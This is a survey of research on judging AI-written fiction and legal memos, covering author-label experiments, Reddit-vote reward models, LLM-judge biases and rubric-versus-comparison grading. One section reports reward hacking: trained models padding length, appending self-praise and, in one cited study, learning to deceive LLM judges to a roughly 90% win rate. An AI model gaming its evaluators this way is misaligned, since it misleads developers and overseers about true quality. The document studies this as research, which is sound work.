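Earlier research had suggested an "AI penalty": people rate a work lower when they believe a machine made it. Much of that research compared different human and AI works, so the works themselves could have caused the difference. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) kept the text the same and changed only the author label. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two stories of about 200 words. Each participant read one story, with a line above it naming a human author, a line naming Claude, or no author line. The 254 Americans in the final sample rated the story's creativity and originality, how much they enjoyed it and how likely they were to recommend it. They also guessed how long it had taken to write.

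| Label | Average rating (1 to 7) | Estimated writing time |
|---|---|---|
| Human author | 4.72 | 148 minutes |
| AI author | 4.52 | 6 minutes |
| No author line | 4.37 | 75 minutes |

The differences in rating were small enough to be chance, and the stories without an author line were rated lowest, which nobody had predicted. But the experiment was too small to rule out a modest penalty for the AI label. Judging by the spread of the ratings, the true effect of the AI label compared with the human one could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 0.6 points to a gain of about 0.2.

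The label had a very large effect on how much work people thought had gone into the story. People who guessed a longer writing time also enjoyed the story more, even among those who knew an AI had written it (a correlation of 0.37). Todasco and Cesare connect this with the effort heuristic, a tendency to infer quality from apparent effort. But they didn't vary perceived effort on its own, so people who liked a story may instead have assumed it had taken longer.

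Participants with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story with the AI label, while those with a high opinion showed no such difference. The label's average effect can therefore be near zero even when some readers do penalise AI stories, and a panel recruited from a writers' association might produce a different average from one recruited from a technology company. The experimenters excluded 43 of the 300 participants because they couldn't correctly say who the author was supposed to be, although most of the 43 had understood the story.

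In a blog post, the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence (2025) wrote that he would never read AI fiction for pleasure, and repeated the remark that if nobody could be bothered to write something, he saw no reason to bother reading it. 404 Media's *ai fiction is easy to detect because its stupid and bad* quotes a researcher, Jenna Russell, who thinks many readers accept some use of AI as long as a human is responsible for the core of the work.

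Whether to call this bias depends on whether a story's quality lies entirely in its words. If it does, the label distorts readers' judgement and a blind test is the right method. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) points to a long tradition in literary studies which holds that a text's meaning depends partly on who readers think wrote it, and why. On that view, a blind test removes something readers legitimately care about. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their blind experiment can't show whether readers would still prefer the AI passages once they knew AI had written them. The dispute hardly matters when comparing an old model with a new one, since both would carry the same label.

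### Whether AI prose has improved

AI writing has won several blind tests. Lawrence organised a public vote on flash fiction (very short stories) by AI and by four novelists: himself, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, an AI story came first and the AI stories scored higher on average. Lawrence pointed out that novelists may not be at their best in flash fiction, and that AI can most easily pass for human in short pieces.

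In March 2026 the *New York Times* published a quiz in which readers chose between AI and human passages. More than 86,000 people took part, and 54% preferred the AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite this as independent support for their findings. With so many participants, the percentage is precise for the people who chose to take the quiz, but it may not apply to other passages because a quiz can include only a few. *AI often makes writing worse. (Even if it makes it better)*, in the Hindustan Times, describes a Villanova University test where this problem is worse, because the test compared only one AI story with one human story. Respondents rated the AI story "higher quality and more absorbing", but the result might concern only those two stories.

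*Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), a paper on teaching models to write scripts, reports that a screenwriter who didn't know which script was which preferred the AI version to the human original in 9 of 15 pairs. Someone choosing at random would pick the AI version at least 9 times about 30% of the time, so the result is compatible with no preference. In the paper's main comparison, between its trained system and the same system without the training, five readers chose the trained version in 49 of 75 judgements. Two of those readers had co-written the paper.

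All of these tests compared AI with people, or one version of a system with another. None gave the same task to successive generations of models, so they can't establish whether AI prose has improved over time. The AI stories' poor results in the 2023 TTCW study can't be compared directly with the fine-tuned models' success in 2025, because the tasks, text lengths and questions all differed.

The quiz also revived the argument over standards. Its closing explanation cited "As well ask men what they think of stone", from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*, as clunky human phrasing, and said AI used to make such mistakes. Persico-Shammas (2026) objects that the phrasing was a creative choice. *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* goes through the quiz passages and argues that the human ones show more skill and intention. For example, it says McCarthy's comparison with stone makes war seem older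 than the people who fight it. Both critics knew which passages were human when they wrote. Their readings are impressions, but anyone can check the details against the text.

Some readers in a blind test may also be able to tell which texts an AI wrote. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer had people read 300 non-fiction articles and say whether a human or an AI had written each one. People who often used language models for writing were very good at this, without any special training. If such a reader also dislikes AI, that dislike can affect their ratings as if the texts were labelled, without the experimenter noticing.

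Researchers have measured the style of current models more thoroughly than the quality of their writing. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), published in September by the marketing firm Graphite, analysed the habits that give AI text away. GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than human writers did before ChatGPT, and used the best-known tells 29% less often than people do. But statements about what something is not were 12 times as common in its writing as in human writing. Claude's score for mannered prose had risen 19% since Opus 4, and Gemini used intensifiers such as "very" 13 times as often as people. Developers may have trained away the habits that the public had learned to spot and let others grow, though the counts alone can't establish that.

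*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) looked for constructions that earlier experiments had found hard for people to process. Leading models overused several of them, including rare word sequences, nouns turned into verbs, and inanimate things as the subjects of sentences. The effects were smaller in essays than in conversations, and models differed noticeably. This is evidence that some AI prose is harder to read than it needs to be, but it is harder to apply to fiction, where a difficult sentence may be deliberate.

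The rest of the dispute relies on impressions, which conflict. *Fabula* (2026), a paper about a storytelling tool built with writers, says new models appear to be getting better at creative writing, though people have still judged their unaided output inferior to human writing. Experimental History lists the novelist and neuroscientist Erik Hoel, the essayist Sam Kriss and Sun among those who recently concluded that language models write badly, and reports no sign that the gap is closing. Agreement among several people who care about prose deserves some weight, as it did in the TTCW study. But these writers knew they were reading AI, chose their own examples, and have a professional interest in the answer.

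In November 2026, *Is AI getting *worse* at writing?* (Fogarty, 2026) quoted a stronger claim from Jared Friedman of Y Combinator, which invests in startups. Friedman wrote that models had become worse at writing as they got better at code and maths, and that the rewards that improve code flatten voice and style. He was inviting applications from startups that would build a better writing model, and he cited no blind test. His explanation is plausible, but the small training experiment by Yin and colleagues is weak evidence that rewards for correct answers don't have to make other writing worse. The copy of the model trained only on maths also got better at open-ended requests, although these weren't specifically for fiction.

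## Automatic scoring of fiction, and training against the score

Human readers are too slow to score every story a model writes in training. Training a model on readers' opinions of fiction therefore requires an automatic scorer that imitates readers, and the scorer must keep agreeing with them as the model learns to get higher scores.

### Pairs of stories from Reddit votes

Users of Reddit's r/WritingPrompts forum post story ideas, reply to each other's ideas with stories, and upvote the stories they like. The forum has 18.9 million subscribers and over a million stories. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) used it to build *LitBench*, a test for automatic judges of fiction, with a training set for making better judges. They turned the votes into pairs of stories in four steps.

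1. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, stories under 50 words, and stories over 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), or roughly 1,500 words.
2. They paired stories with clearly different vote counts. The gap had to be at least 25% of the winner's votes, so a story with 14 votes could beat one with 10, but a story with 13 couldn't.
3. They kept a pair only if the winner was the later of the two. An earlier story has more time to collect votes, so its lead may mean little.
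4. They balanced the lengths. The winner was the longer story in 65% of the remaining pairs, so a scorer could have got 65% right by counting words. The researchers removed pairs until winners were as often shorter as longer.

The filtering left 43,827 training pairs, all from before 2023, and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards. It mattered more than the amount of data. A small scorer trained on pairs chosen without regard to posting times never got beyond 65% on the test, although it had many times more training pairs. A scorer trained without the length balancing reached 70%, but its scores strongly favoured the longer story.

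The simplest scorer was a reward model of the Bradley–Terry type. It reads one story at a time and returns a number r. Its predicted chance that readers prefer story A to story B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with e^r as each story's strength. Training then reduces

loss = −ln P(winner beats loser).

If the scorer puts the winner 2 points ahead, P is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it puts the winner 2 points behind, P is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13, so confident mistakes change the scorer most. The researchers also trained models that take both stories and output "A" or "B". Some of these first wrote out their reasoning, imitating GPT-4.1.

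| Judge | Agreement with the votes |
|---|---|
| Trained reward model, one score per story | 78% |
| Trained model that answers A or B | 78% |
| The same, with written reasoning first | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no special training | 73% |
| GPT-4.1, no special training | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no special training | 58% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of the unmodified LLM judges, and a much smaller model beat it after training on the votes.

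All of these stories came from Reddit users, so Fein and colleagues checked whether the reward model also worked on AI fiction. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked out the best and the worst for each prompt. When 46 crowd-workers in Britain and the United States compared the two, they chose the story the model had rated best 57% of the time and the one it had rated worst 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. Some of what the reward model learned therefore carries over to new stories, but the effect is small for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 drafts. Some of the shortfall may arise because ordinary readers often disagree about the same pair.

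### What an upvote measures

An upvote records that somebody saw a story and liked it enough to click. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that people also vote for social reasons, such as altruism, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. The researchers read 50 of the pairs themselves and found that the winning stories often had a surprising twist or a good joke. In one winning story, a tyrant queen wins over her opponents with absurd politeness. The losing stories tended to be dry or confusing, but their grammar was generally no worse.

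A reward model trained on these votes would probably give a higher score to the draft in which the woman finds her father's letter, because the letter is a twist and the draft with the unopened drawers has none. That ranking might correctly predict the votes, but trained writers might still choose the other draft.

Pooling votes also hides differences between voters. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, describes an analysis by Garbacea and colleagues of 115 people who had voted on AI answers in an online arena. The researchers fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking of the models to each person's votes. On average, these rankings had a correlation of only 0.04 with the ranking from everyone's votes together. The correlation must be low partly because one person's votes provide little data for a ranking, and a different rating method gave 0.43. Even at 0.43, the overall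 ranking is a poor guide to what a particular reader will like.

LitBench may also overstate how good automatic judges are, because a confusing story is easy to mark down. WritingPreferenceBench is a harder test. Its pairs contain no grammatical or factual errors and match in length, according to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026). Eleven professional evaluators, after eight hours of practice with the rubric, scored the texts for creativity, style and emotional resonance, and a pair counted only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 14 language models as judges on this benchmark. On average, they agreed with the professionals 53.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reward models averaged 58.2%. These low scores don't simply reflect pairs on which people had no preference, since most evaluators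 agreed on every pair.

### Biases of LLM judges

Researchers have known since at least 2023 that LLM judges can favour an answer for its position, its length or its style, or because they wrote it themselves. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured how far this has changed. They took pairs of answers with a known better answer, changed one thing that shouldn't matter, and checked whether the judge changed its verdict. A judge may also change its mind when it sees an identical prompt again, so they subtracted that:

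bias = share of verdicts changed by the alteration − share changed by plain repetition.

If swapping two answers changes 25 verdicts in 100 and repetition changes 4, the position bias is 21 points.

Position bias has nearly disappeared, falling from 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, both judges from 2024, to at most 6 for five models from 2026. Length bias has partly reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured answers that the researchers had padded, whereas the 2026 judges penalise them and wrongly reject some that are better. Emotional tone and invented citations affect the judges at least as much as they did in 2024.

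Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each answer without writing any text and cost about a thirty-seventh as much as an LLM judge. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%. But the test used answers to maths and science questions, where tone is irrelevant. Readers judge a story partly by its tone, so researchers would have to ask readers which version is better before calling a preference for a sad version a bias.

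An evaluator can remove position bias by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts. *EnGRICH* (2026), which still uses LitBench as a test, does this, so it needs 4,960 verdicts for 2,480 pairs.

A judge's preference for its own writing is harder to correct. If Claude prefers Claude's story to GPT's, Claude may be biased or the story may be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes how to separate the two on verifiable tasks, where an answer key shows whether the judge's own answer was better. Fiction has no answer key, so the evaluator needs human verdicts on the same stories. The same paper reviews evidence that judges also favour models from their own family, and even unrelated models that behave similarly.

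One plausible cause of self-preference is that a judge favours text it finds predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested this with 1,400 pieces of flash fiction. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, made a model's own stories more predictable but barely moved its preferences as a judge in that direction. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling a text as the judge's own work or as another's can also bias the verdict in either direction.

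These biases can change which model ranks first. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, found that replacing one LLM judge with another often reordered the models. The judges' rankings typically had a correlation of 0.35 or less with those of human panels. The paper recommends combining judges from several companies and periodically checking their rankings against human ones. If a company uses its own model to judge its next one and the win rate goes up, the new stories may be better or may only match the judge's biases more closely.

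### Word distance as a cheap score

Some researchers avoid judges altogether and calculate a creativity score from the words. The Divergent Association Task asks a person or a model for ten words that are as different from each other as possible. A program converts each word into a vector, a list of numbers based on which other words it tends to appear with. It then measures the similarity of each pair by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Ten words make 45 pairs, and

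score = 100 × (1 − average similarity of the 45 pairs).

People who score higher also tend to do better on other creativity tests. A related measure for stories, Divergent Semantic Integration, averages the distances between the words of a whole text. Its scores correlate strongly with human ratings of creativity in short narratives.

Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, gave the word task to language models and compared their scores with those of 100,000 people. GPT-4 beat the human average, but the more creative half of the people scored higher on average than any model. The study appeared in January 2026, but its newest models date from June 2025, and its stories came only from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna, a small open model. Its finding that human plot summaries and haikus scored higher than AI ones is therefore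 not evidence about current models.

The study does show how the score can mislead. Each list is scored separately, so a model can do well with nearly the same ten words every time. GPT-4-turbo put "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists, and GPT-4 put "microscope" in 70%, while the most common human choice, "car", appeared in 1.4% of human lists. GPT-4's scores also rose when the researchers made its choice of words more random. In the story about the father's house, changing the desk to a volcano would probably raise the score.

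In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 35 models with 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models chose sets of ten words that were further apart in meaning, but each increase in size helped less than the last, and plot summaries for 250 films showed the same levelling off. The scores alone can't show whether large models have stopped becoming more inventive or the measure is near its limit. A limit is plausible because ten English words can only be so far apart, and a coherent plot has to stay on its subject.

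### Training a model on its own comparisons

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained a model to write fiction without human votes. They relied on the idea that recognising the better of two stories is easier than writing it. To test this, they had Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, write several stories for a prompt and choose one by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2 chose these selected stories over single drafts more than half the time, and more often as the number of drafts grew.

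The paper also works out what a judge adds when it chooses between two drafts:

gain = (average difference in quality between drafts) × (judge's skill).

Skill here is the judge's chance of picking the better draft minus one half, with more weight on pairs that differ more. If two drafts always differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, the gain over a random choice is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04. The gain is zero if all the drafts are equally good or the judge is guessing, and negative if the judge tends to pick the worse draft.

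The training method uses a frozen copy of the original model as the judge.

1. The model writes eight stories for a prompt.
2. The judge compares every pair on one criterion at a time. A story's score on that criterion is the share of the other seven stories it beats.
3. The newest criterion counts for half of the reward, and the earlier ones share the other half equally.
4. Training makes stories with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.
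5. After every 100 steps, a new criterion joins the rubric. The first asks whether the story follows the prompt, the next two cover plot and character, and the thirteenth and last is originality.

At step 250, for example, character counts for 1/2 and the two earlier criteria for 1/4 each. A story that beats six of the other seven on character, three on plot and four on following the prompt gets

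1/2 × 6/7 + 1/4 × 3/7 + 1/4 × 4/7 = 0.68.

The average in such a group is always 0.5, so training makes this story more likely.

Three professionals with creative writing experience, who had no part in the training, then each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the trained model's story to the original Qwen3-4B's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons, with a kappa of 0.55. This is good evidence that the trained model is an improvement over the original.

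Three language models also judged the trained model on a public creative writing benchmark. The benchmark reports Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The last column of the table converts each win rate into the Elo gain it would imply by itself, using the formula 400 × log₁₀(win rate / (1 − win rate)).

| Judge | Elo gain over the original | Rubric score, before and after | Win rate against the original | Elo gain implied by the win rate |
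|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 577 | 45.4 → 50.1 | 69.3% | 141 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 105 | 40.8 → 40.0 | 59.2% | 65 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 524 | 51.2 → 58.1 | 65.4% | 111 |

The paper warns against comparing Elo ratings across judges. Each judge's scale starts from 1,000 for the original model, but a point on one scale isn't necessarily worth the same as a point on another. The benchmark's ratings also depend on the size of each win and on results against other models, so a judge that gives larger margins will spread the ratings further. A lead of 577 points would normally mean winning about 97% of the time, but GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model in only 69% of direct comparisons. Claude, scoring stories one at a time, rated the trained model slightly lower than the original.

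These results are limited evidence of literary quality, because Qwen3-4B is a weak writer. Before training, it won only 12% of comparisons judged by GPT-5.2 against the 8-billion-parameter version of the same model, and 2% against the 14-billion version. Training raised those figures to 40% and 28%, so it still lost most comparisons with larger models that hadn't had the training. The annotators didn't compare it with a leading model or a human author. A model could win 70% of comparisons with its earlier version by going from dreadful to mediocre or from good to excellent.

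### A reward model that explains its choices

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) built a scorer that writes an analysis of two story continuations, covering features such as plot, character and originality, before choosing the better one. They had over 4,000 pairs labelled with the preferred continuation but not the reasons for the preference. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the reasons, and kept only the roughly 1,400 analyses whose verdict matched the label and stayed the same when the order of the continuations was swapped. They trained the scorer first to imitate these analyses, then on the remaining pairs and on others where several language models agreed on the better continuation, with a reward of +1 for a matching verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

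On 500 test pairs judged by professional screenwriters, Li and colleagues' scorer agreed with the screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for a Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size as the scorer. In LitBench, by contrast, written reasoning made a scorer worse. Fein and colleagues only trained their scorer to imitate another model's reasoning, whereas Li and colleagues added the round of practice, which improved agreement by about five points. The Bradley–Terry model may also have scored lower because it had far fewer human-judged pairs to learn from than the one trained on Reddit votes.

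The paper's main text attributes the training labels to professional screenwriters, but an appendix attributes them to language models. If the appendix is right, the scorer learned other models' preferences, though screenwriters judged the test pairs in both accounts. The scorer's written analysis may help a developer spot a bad verdict, but it may not describe what determined the verdict. In the LitBench study, judges that discussed the plot were right more often, but most other features of their explanations had little relation to accuracy.

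Li and colleagues then used the scorer to train a 72-billion-parameter story model. In 300 comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger opponent than Qwen3-4B, human annotators preferred the story model's output 59.1% of the time and Gemini's 25.4%, with the rest tied. However, the story model had already been trained on a large body of fiction and on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels, formatted as the same kind of task, so the scorer accounts for only part of the result. A closer test compares it with a model trained the same way but with the Bradley–Terry scorer as the reward. Annotators preferred the model trained with the written-analysis scorer 62.7% of the time.

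### When the score rises and the stories don't

A scorer's small biases matter more in training than in a one-off comparison, because over-optimisation can make the model consistently write to suit them. Lukassen and colleagues found that typed decision models tended to mark an answer down for an invented citation, often moving its probability by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict. An evaluator counting wins would miss this shift, but a developer using the probability as a reward would be training the model to avoid citations, perhaps even genuine ones.

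*Writing-Zero* (2025) measured two such habits in creative writing. Reward models tended to give higher marks to longer responses and to responses that ended by explaining their own merits. A model trained on an ordinary reward score wrote responses that were 45% longer than those of a model trained on pairwise comparisons, and its self-praise was seven times as long.

Motwani and colleagues trained a model on a fixed rubric. Its rewards rose steadily, but its win rate against the original model did not improve consistently. It repeated phrases more than before training, and one of its stories broke into stray symbols mid-sentence. When they trained models on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, scores on that criterion kept rising, while overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. Their method therefore changes the rubric every 100 steps.

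*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which a small model reached a win rate of about 90% in creative writing by learning to deceive LLM judges. A leaderboard that relied on such judges would have shown this as a large gain in AI fiction.

Pairwise comparison seems to be the most useful remedy so far. Absolute scores can drift upwards for every story at once, but when stories are compared in pairs, one story's score can rise only if another's falls. Motwani and colleagues tested pairwise comparison separately from the changing rubric, with GPT-5.2 as the judge.

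| Training method | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% |
| Changing rubric, absolute scores | 55.7% |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% |
| Changing rubric, pairwise comparisons | 73.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the comparisons. The changing rubric helped a little, and only when combined with them. The order of the criteria hardly mattered, since three random orders did at least as well as the planned one. The traditional safeguard of penalising the model for drifting too far from the original may well prevent over-optimisation, but here it also prevented the improvement, cutting the win rate to 50.5%.

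Another remedy is to change the judge. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) pits a generator against a detector and uses the results to repeatedly refine an LLM judge's instructions. This may close the loopholes the generator finds, but a model trained against the final judge could still learn to exploit others.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) used LLM judges to reward answers to school maths problems and found them easy to exploit there too, although every problem had a definite answer. In maths, a developer can replace the judge with an answer key, but in fiction the developer has to go back to human readers, preferably ones who had no part in training the scorer.

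## Legal work graded by checklist and by comparison

Two legal memos can rely on the same authorities and still differ in how well they would prepare a client for a dispute. Evaluators usually measure this difference with a rubric or by comparing the memos directly, and they seldom explain why they chose one method over the other.

### Three versions of every task

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers graded work on the same 30 tasks both by checklist and by comparison. The tasks came from a private collection belonging to Harvey, which makes AI software for law firms. One task is to write an email telling a client what it may not do between signing a deal and closing it. Another is to write counter-arguments to a brief. Lawyers had written a separate rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task.

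To test which method is better at recognising good work, the researchers needed texts whose order of quality they already knew. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three versions of each piece of work, using instructions that differed only in the level set for six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance). All six were set to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate", so the intended order didn't depend on either grading method. Taking the order from rubric scores or from comparisons would have favoured that method by definition. Court results wouldn't have worked either, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts.

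The test may still lean slightly towards comparison, because the researchers had GPT-5.4 compare texts in pairs to confirm that the quality levels were distinguishable. It chose "excellent" over "good" 69 times out of 100, and "good" over "intermediate" 67 times. Other ways of creating the levels gave up to 90, but the researchers wanted a harder test. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience also reviewed several ways of varying the quality and found this one realistic for the work of junior lawyers.

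Fifty-one lawyers took part, with a median of 10 years in practice. For each task, a lawyer received one text from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed. The lawyers switched methods from one task to the next. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
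| Pairs in which the higher-level text came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

For rubrics, the higher-level text came out ahead if it got more points, and a tie counted as half.

The rank correlation needs more explanation. For each task, the researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgements into a single order of the three levels, using average scores for the rubrics and the Bradley–Terry model for the comparisons. With three levels and no ties, the correlation with the intended order is

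ρ = 1 − (sum of d²) / 4,

where d is the difference between a level's place in one order and its place in the other. A perfect match gives 1. Swapping two neighbouring levels gives 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, and reversing the order gives 1 − 8/4 = −1. Random orders average 0, so the rubrics' 0.150 is only a little better than shuffling.

### What pooling does to a small advantage

A single comparison was right 13 percentage points more often than a pair of rubric scores. This advantage seems small next to the gap between 0.908 and 0.150. Pooling accounts for most of the difference between these two results.

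Each of the 30 tasks has three pairs of levels, which makes 90 pairs. If the 1,530 comparisons were evenly spread, each pair would get 17 (in fact they got between 11 and 23). Suppose that each comparison is right 67% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least 9 of the 17 are right is

P = sum over k from 9 to 17 of C(17, k) × 0.67ᵏ × 0.33¹⁷⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.93,

where C(17, k) is the number of ways to choose which k comparisons are right. The pooled comparisons actually put 82 of the 90 pairs in the intended order, or 91%. For a hit rate of 54.2%, the same formula gives about 64%, and the pooled rubric scores ordered 57% of the pairs correctly. That is only a rough check, because the researchers averaged the rubric scores and didn't count votes.

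The independence assumption looks reasonable here. Two independent votes that are each right 66.9% of the time would agree 0.669² + 0.331² = 55.7% of the time, and Yang and colleagues found that two lawyers judging the same pair of levels agreed 55.3% of the time.

A panel of 17 lawyers can therefore order these texts reliably, but a law firm that asks one lawyer to choose between two drafts should expect the intended answer only two times in three. Adding raters makes rubric grading more accurate only if the rubric tends to favour the better text. Otherwise, the average score approaches the rubric's own ranking, even if that ranking is wrong.

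### The longer text usually won

The higher-level text was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so always choosing the longer text would have identified the higher level much more often than the lawyers did. If the lawyers simply prefer long memos, pooling their judgements can't remove that bias, because they share it.

The lawyers also worked fast. In half of the pairs, one text was at least 595 words longer than the other. At 250 words a minute, reading just the extra words would take longer than the median comparison did. Each lawyer saw the same three texts in different pairs and could rely on earlier reading, but some must have skimmed, and few could have had time to look up a citation.

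Yang and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up in which they reversed the difference in length. They kept the "excellent" text and had Claude rewrite the weaker one to a target of

new length = 2 × (length of the excellent text) − (old length of the weaker text).

If the excellent text had 1,400 words and the weaker one 700, the new version of the weaker one would have about 2,100. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent text won 43.7% of these pairs, down from 70.3% the first time.

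The researchers split the original advantage into a part L that goes with length and a remainder Q, assuming that being longer helps the excellent text exactly as much as being shorter hurts it:

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L and 0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L.

Solving these gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. About two-thirds of the advantage over guessing was associated with length, and between texts of equal length, the excellent one would win about 57% of the time. With 17 votes at that rate, the majority would be right about 72% of the time, well below 93%. The estimate of Q is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.007 to 0.132.

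The rubrics' 54.2% no longer looks so far behind, but the follow-up tested only comparisons, and length may have raised the rubric scores too.

None of this proves that the lawyers were biased. A longer memo may cover an exception that the shorter one leaves out, and Claude may have added useful analysis when it had to fill 2,100 words. The lawyers also favoured the higher-level text only slightly more often when the gap in length was large, choosing it in 65.7% of the pairs in the quarter with the largest gaps and 64.0% in the quarter with the smallest.

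### Why the rubrics scarcely told the versions apart

Yang and colleagues found that texts from different quality levels got the same points on a given criterion about three-quarters of the time. When an "excellent" text was compared with a "good" one on a criterion, the excellent text got more points in 13.3% of comparisons and fewer in 11.1%.

That isn't surprising, because one model wrote all three texts from the same documents. If the rubric gives two points for finding the governing statute, all three versions will probably find it or all three will miss it. The rubrics may have missed real differences in judgement and nuance, or the versions may have barely differed in what a client would need, and the "excellent" one was mainly longer. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because its only evidence that the levels differ in quality is the instruction to Claude, one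 lawyer's review and GPT-5.4's comparisons.

The rubrics also came from a single supplier. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the criteria matched one of the six qualities in Claude's instructions, but most of those concerned completeness. A rubric with more criteria for judgement might have done better. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of methods for grading written legal answers, adds that nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers. He also objects that the experiment raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real answers differ in which legal issues they address, a difference that rubrics are good at measuring.

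Yang and colleagues partly tested this objection with texts that mixed strengths and weaknesses, though no lawyers judged these texts. GPT-5.4 still did better when it compared texts than when it used rubrics, favouring the stronger text 58% of the time rather than 45%.

Results varied with the lawyers' experience, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice favoured the higher-level text in only 55.7% of comparisons, against 74.6% for those with three years or less. The more experienced group was also close to guessing with the rubrics, at 50.6%. Long experience may make lawyers less impressed by a thorough-looking memo, but the two groups had only seven and three members, so the difference may be due to chance.

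### LLM judges of the same texts

The researchers also gave the texts to eight LLM judges. All eight recovered the intended order better by comparison than with the rubrics. Five of them show the range:

| Judge | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
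| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 looks much better than the lawyers, but any judge that prefers longer texts would score high here, and nobody tested these judges on pairs with the lengths reversed.

GPT-5.4 did poorly with the rubrics because it deducted more points from the better versions. The rubrics subtract points for faults such as invented or irrelevant material. GPT-5.4 awarded the "intermediate", "good" and "excellent" versions an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points and deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0, so "excellent" had the lowest total (7.3, against 7.5 for "intermediate" and 7.6 for "good"). Without the deductions, the share of tasks in which "excellent" beat "intermediate" rose from 37% to 83%. Removing the deductions made little difference to the lawyers' results. A longer text has more room for faults, so a rubric that counts every fault can penalize a thorough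 answer.

A model that agrees with lawyers doesn't necessarily have good judgement either. Rankings based on GPT-5.4-mini's comparisons correlated with the lawyers' rankings at 0.611, compared with 0.375 for the larger GPT-5.4. The smaller model's choices were also the easiest to predict from surface features such as word count and the number of headings. It may have agreed with the lawyers because the same features influenced both. If so, a developer who chose a judge for its agreement with lawyers could be selecting for the lawyers' biases.

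### Checklists that lawyers agree on

Rubrics have worked better elsewhere in law. Nagl describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 markers graded each script using a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. The highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points, on a scale with a maximum of 18. In a different experiment, the spread was 5.25 points among markers without a points scheme and 2.94 among markers with one.

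A points scheme can also help LLM judges. Nagl reports that GPT-5's agreement with human markers on German public-law exams rose from 0.58 to 0.91 when it received the model solution and the points scheme. On criminal-law exams it rose from 0.31 to 0.60. The same additions made a later model, GPT-5.1, agree less with the human markers.

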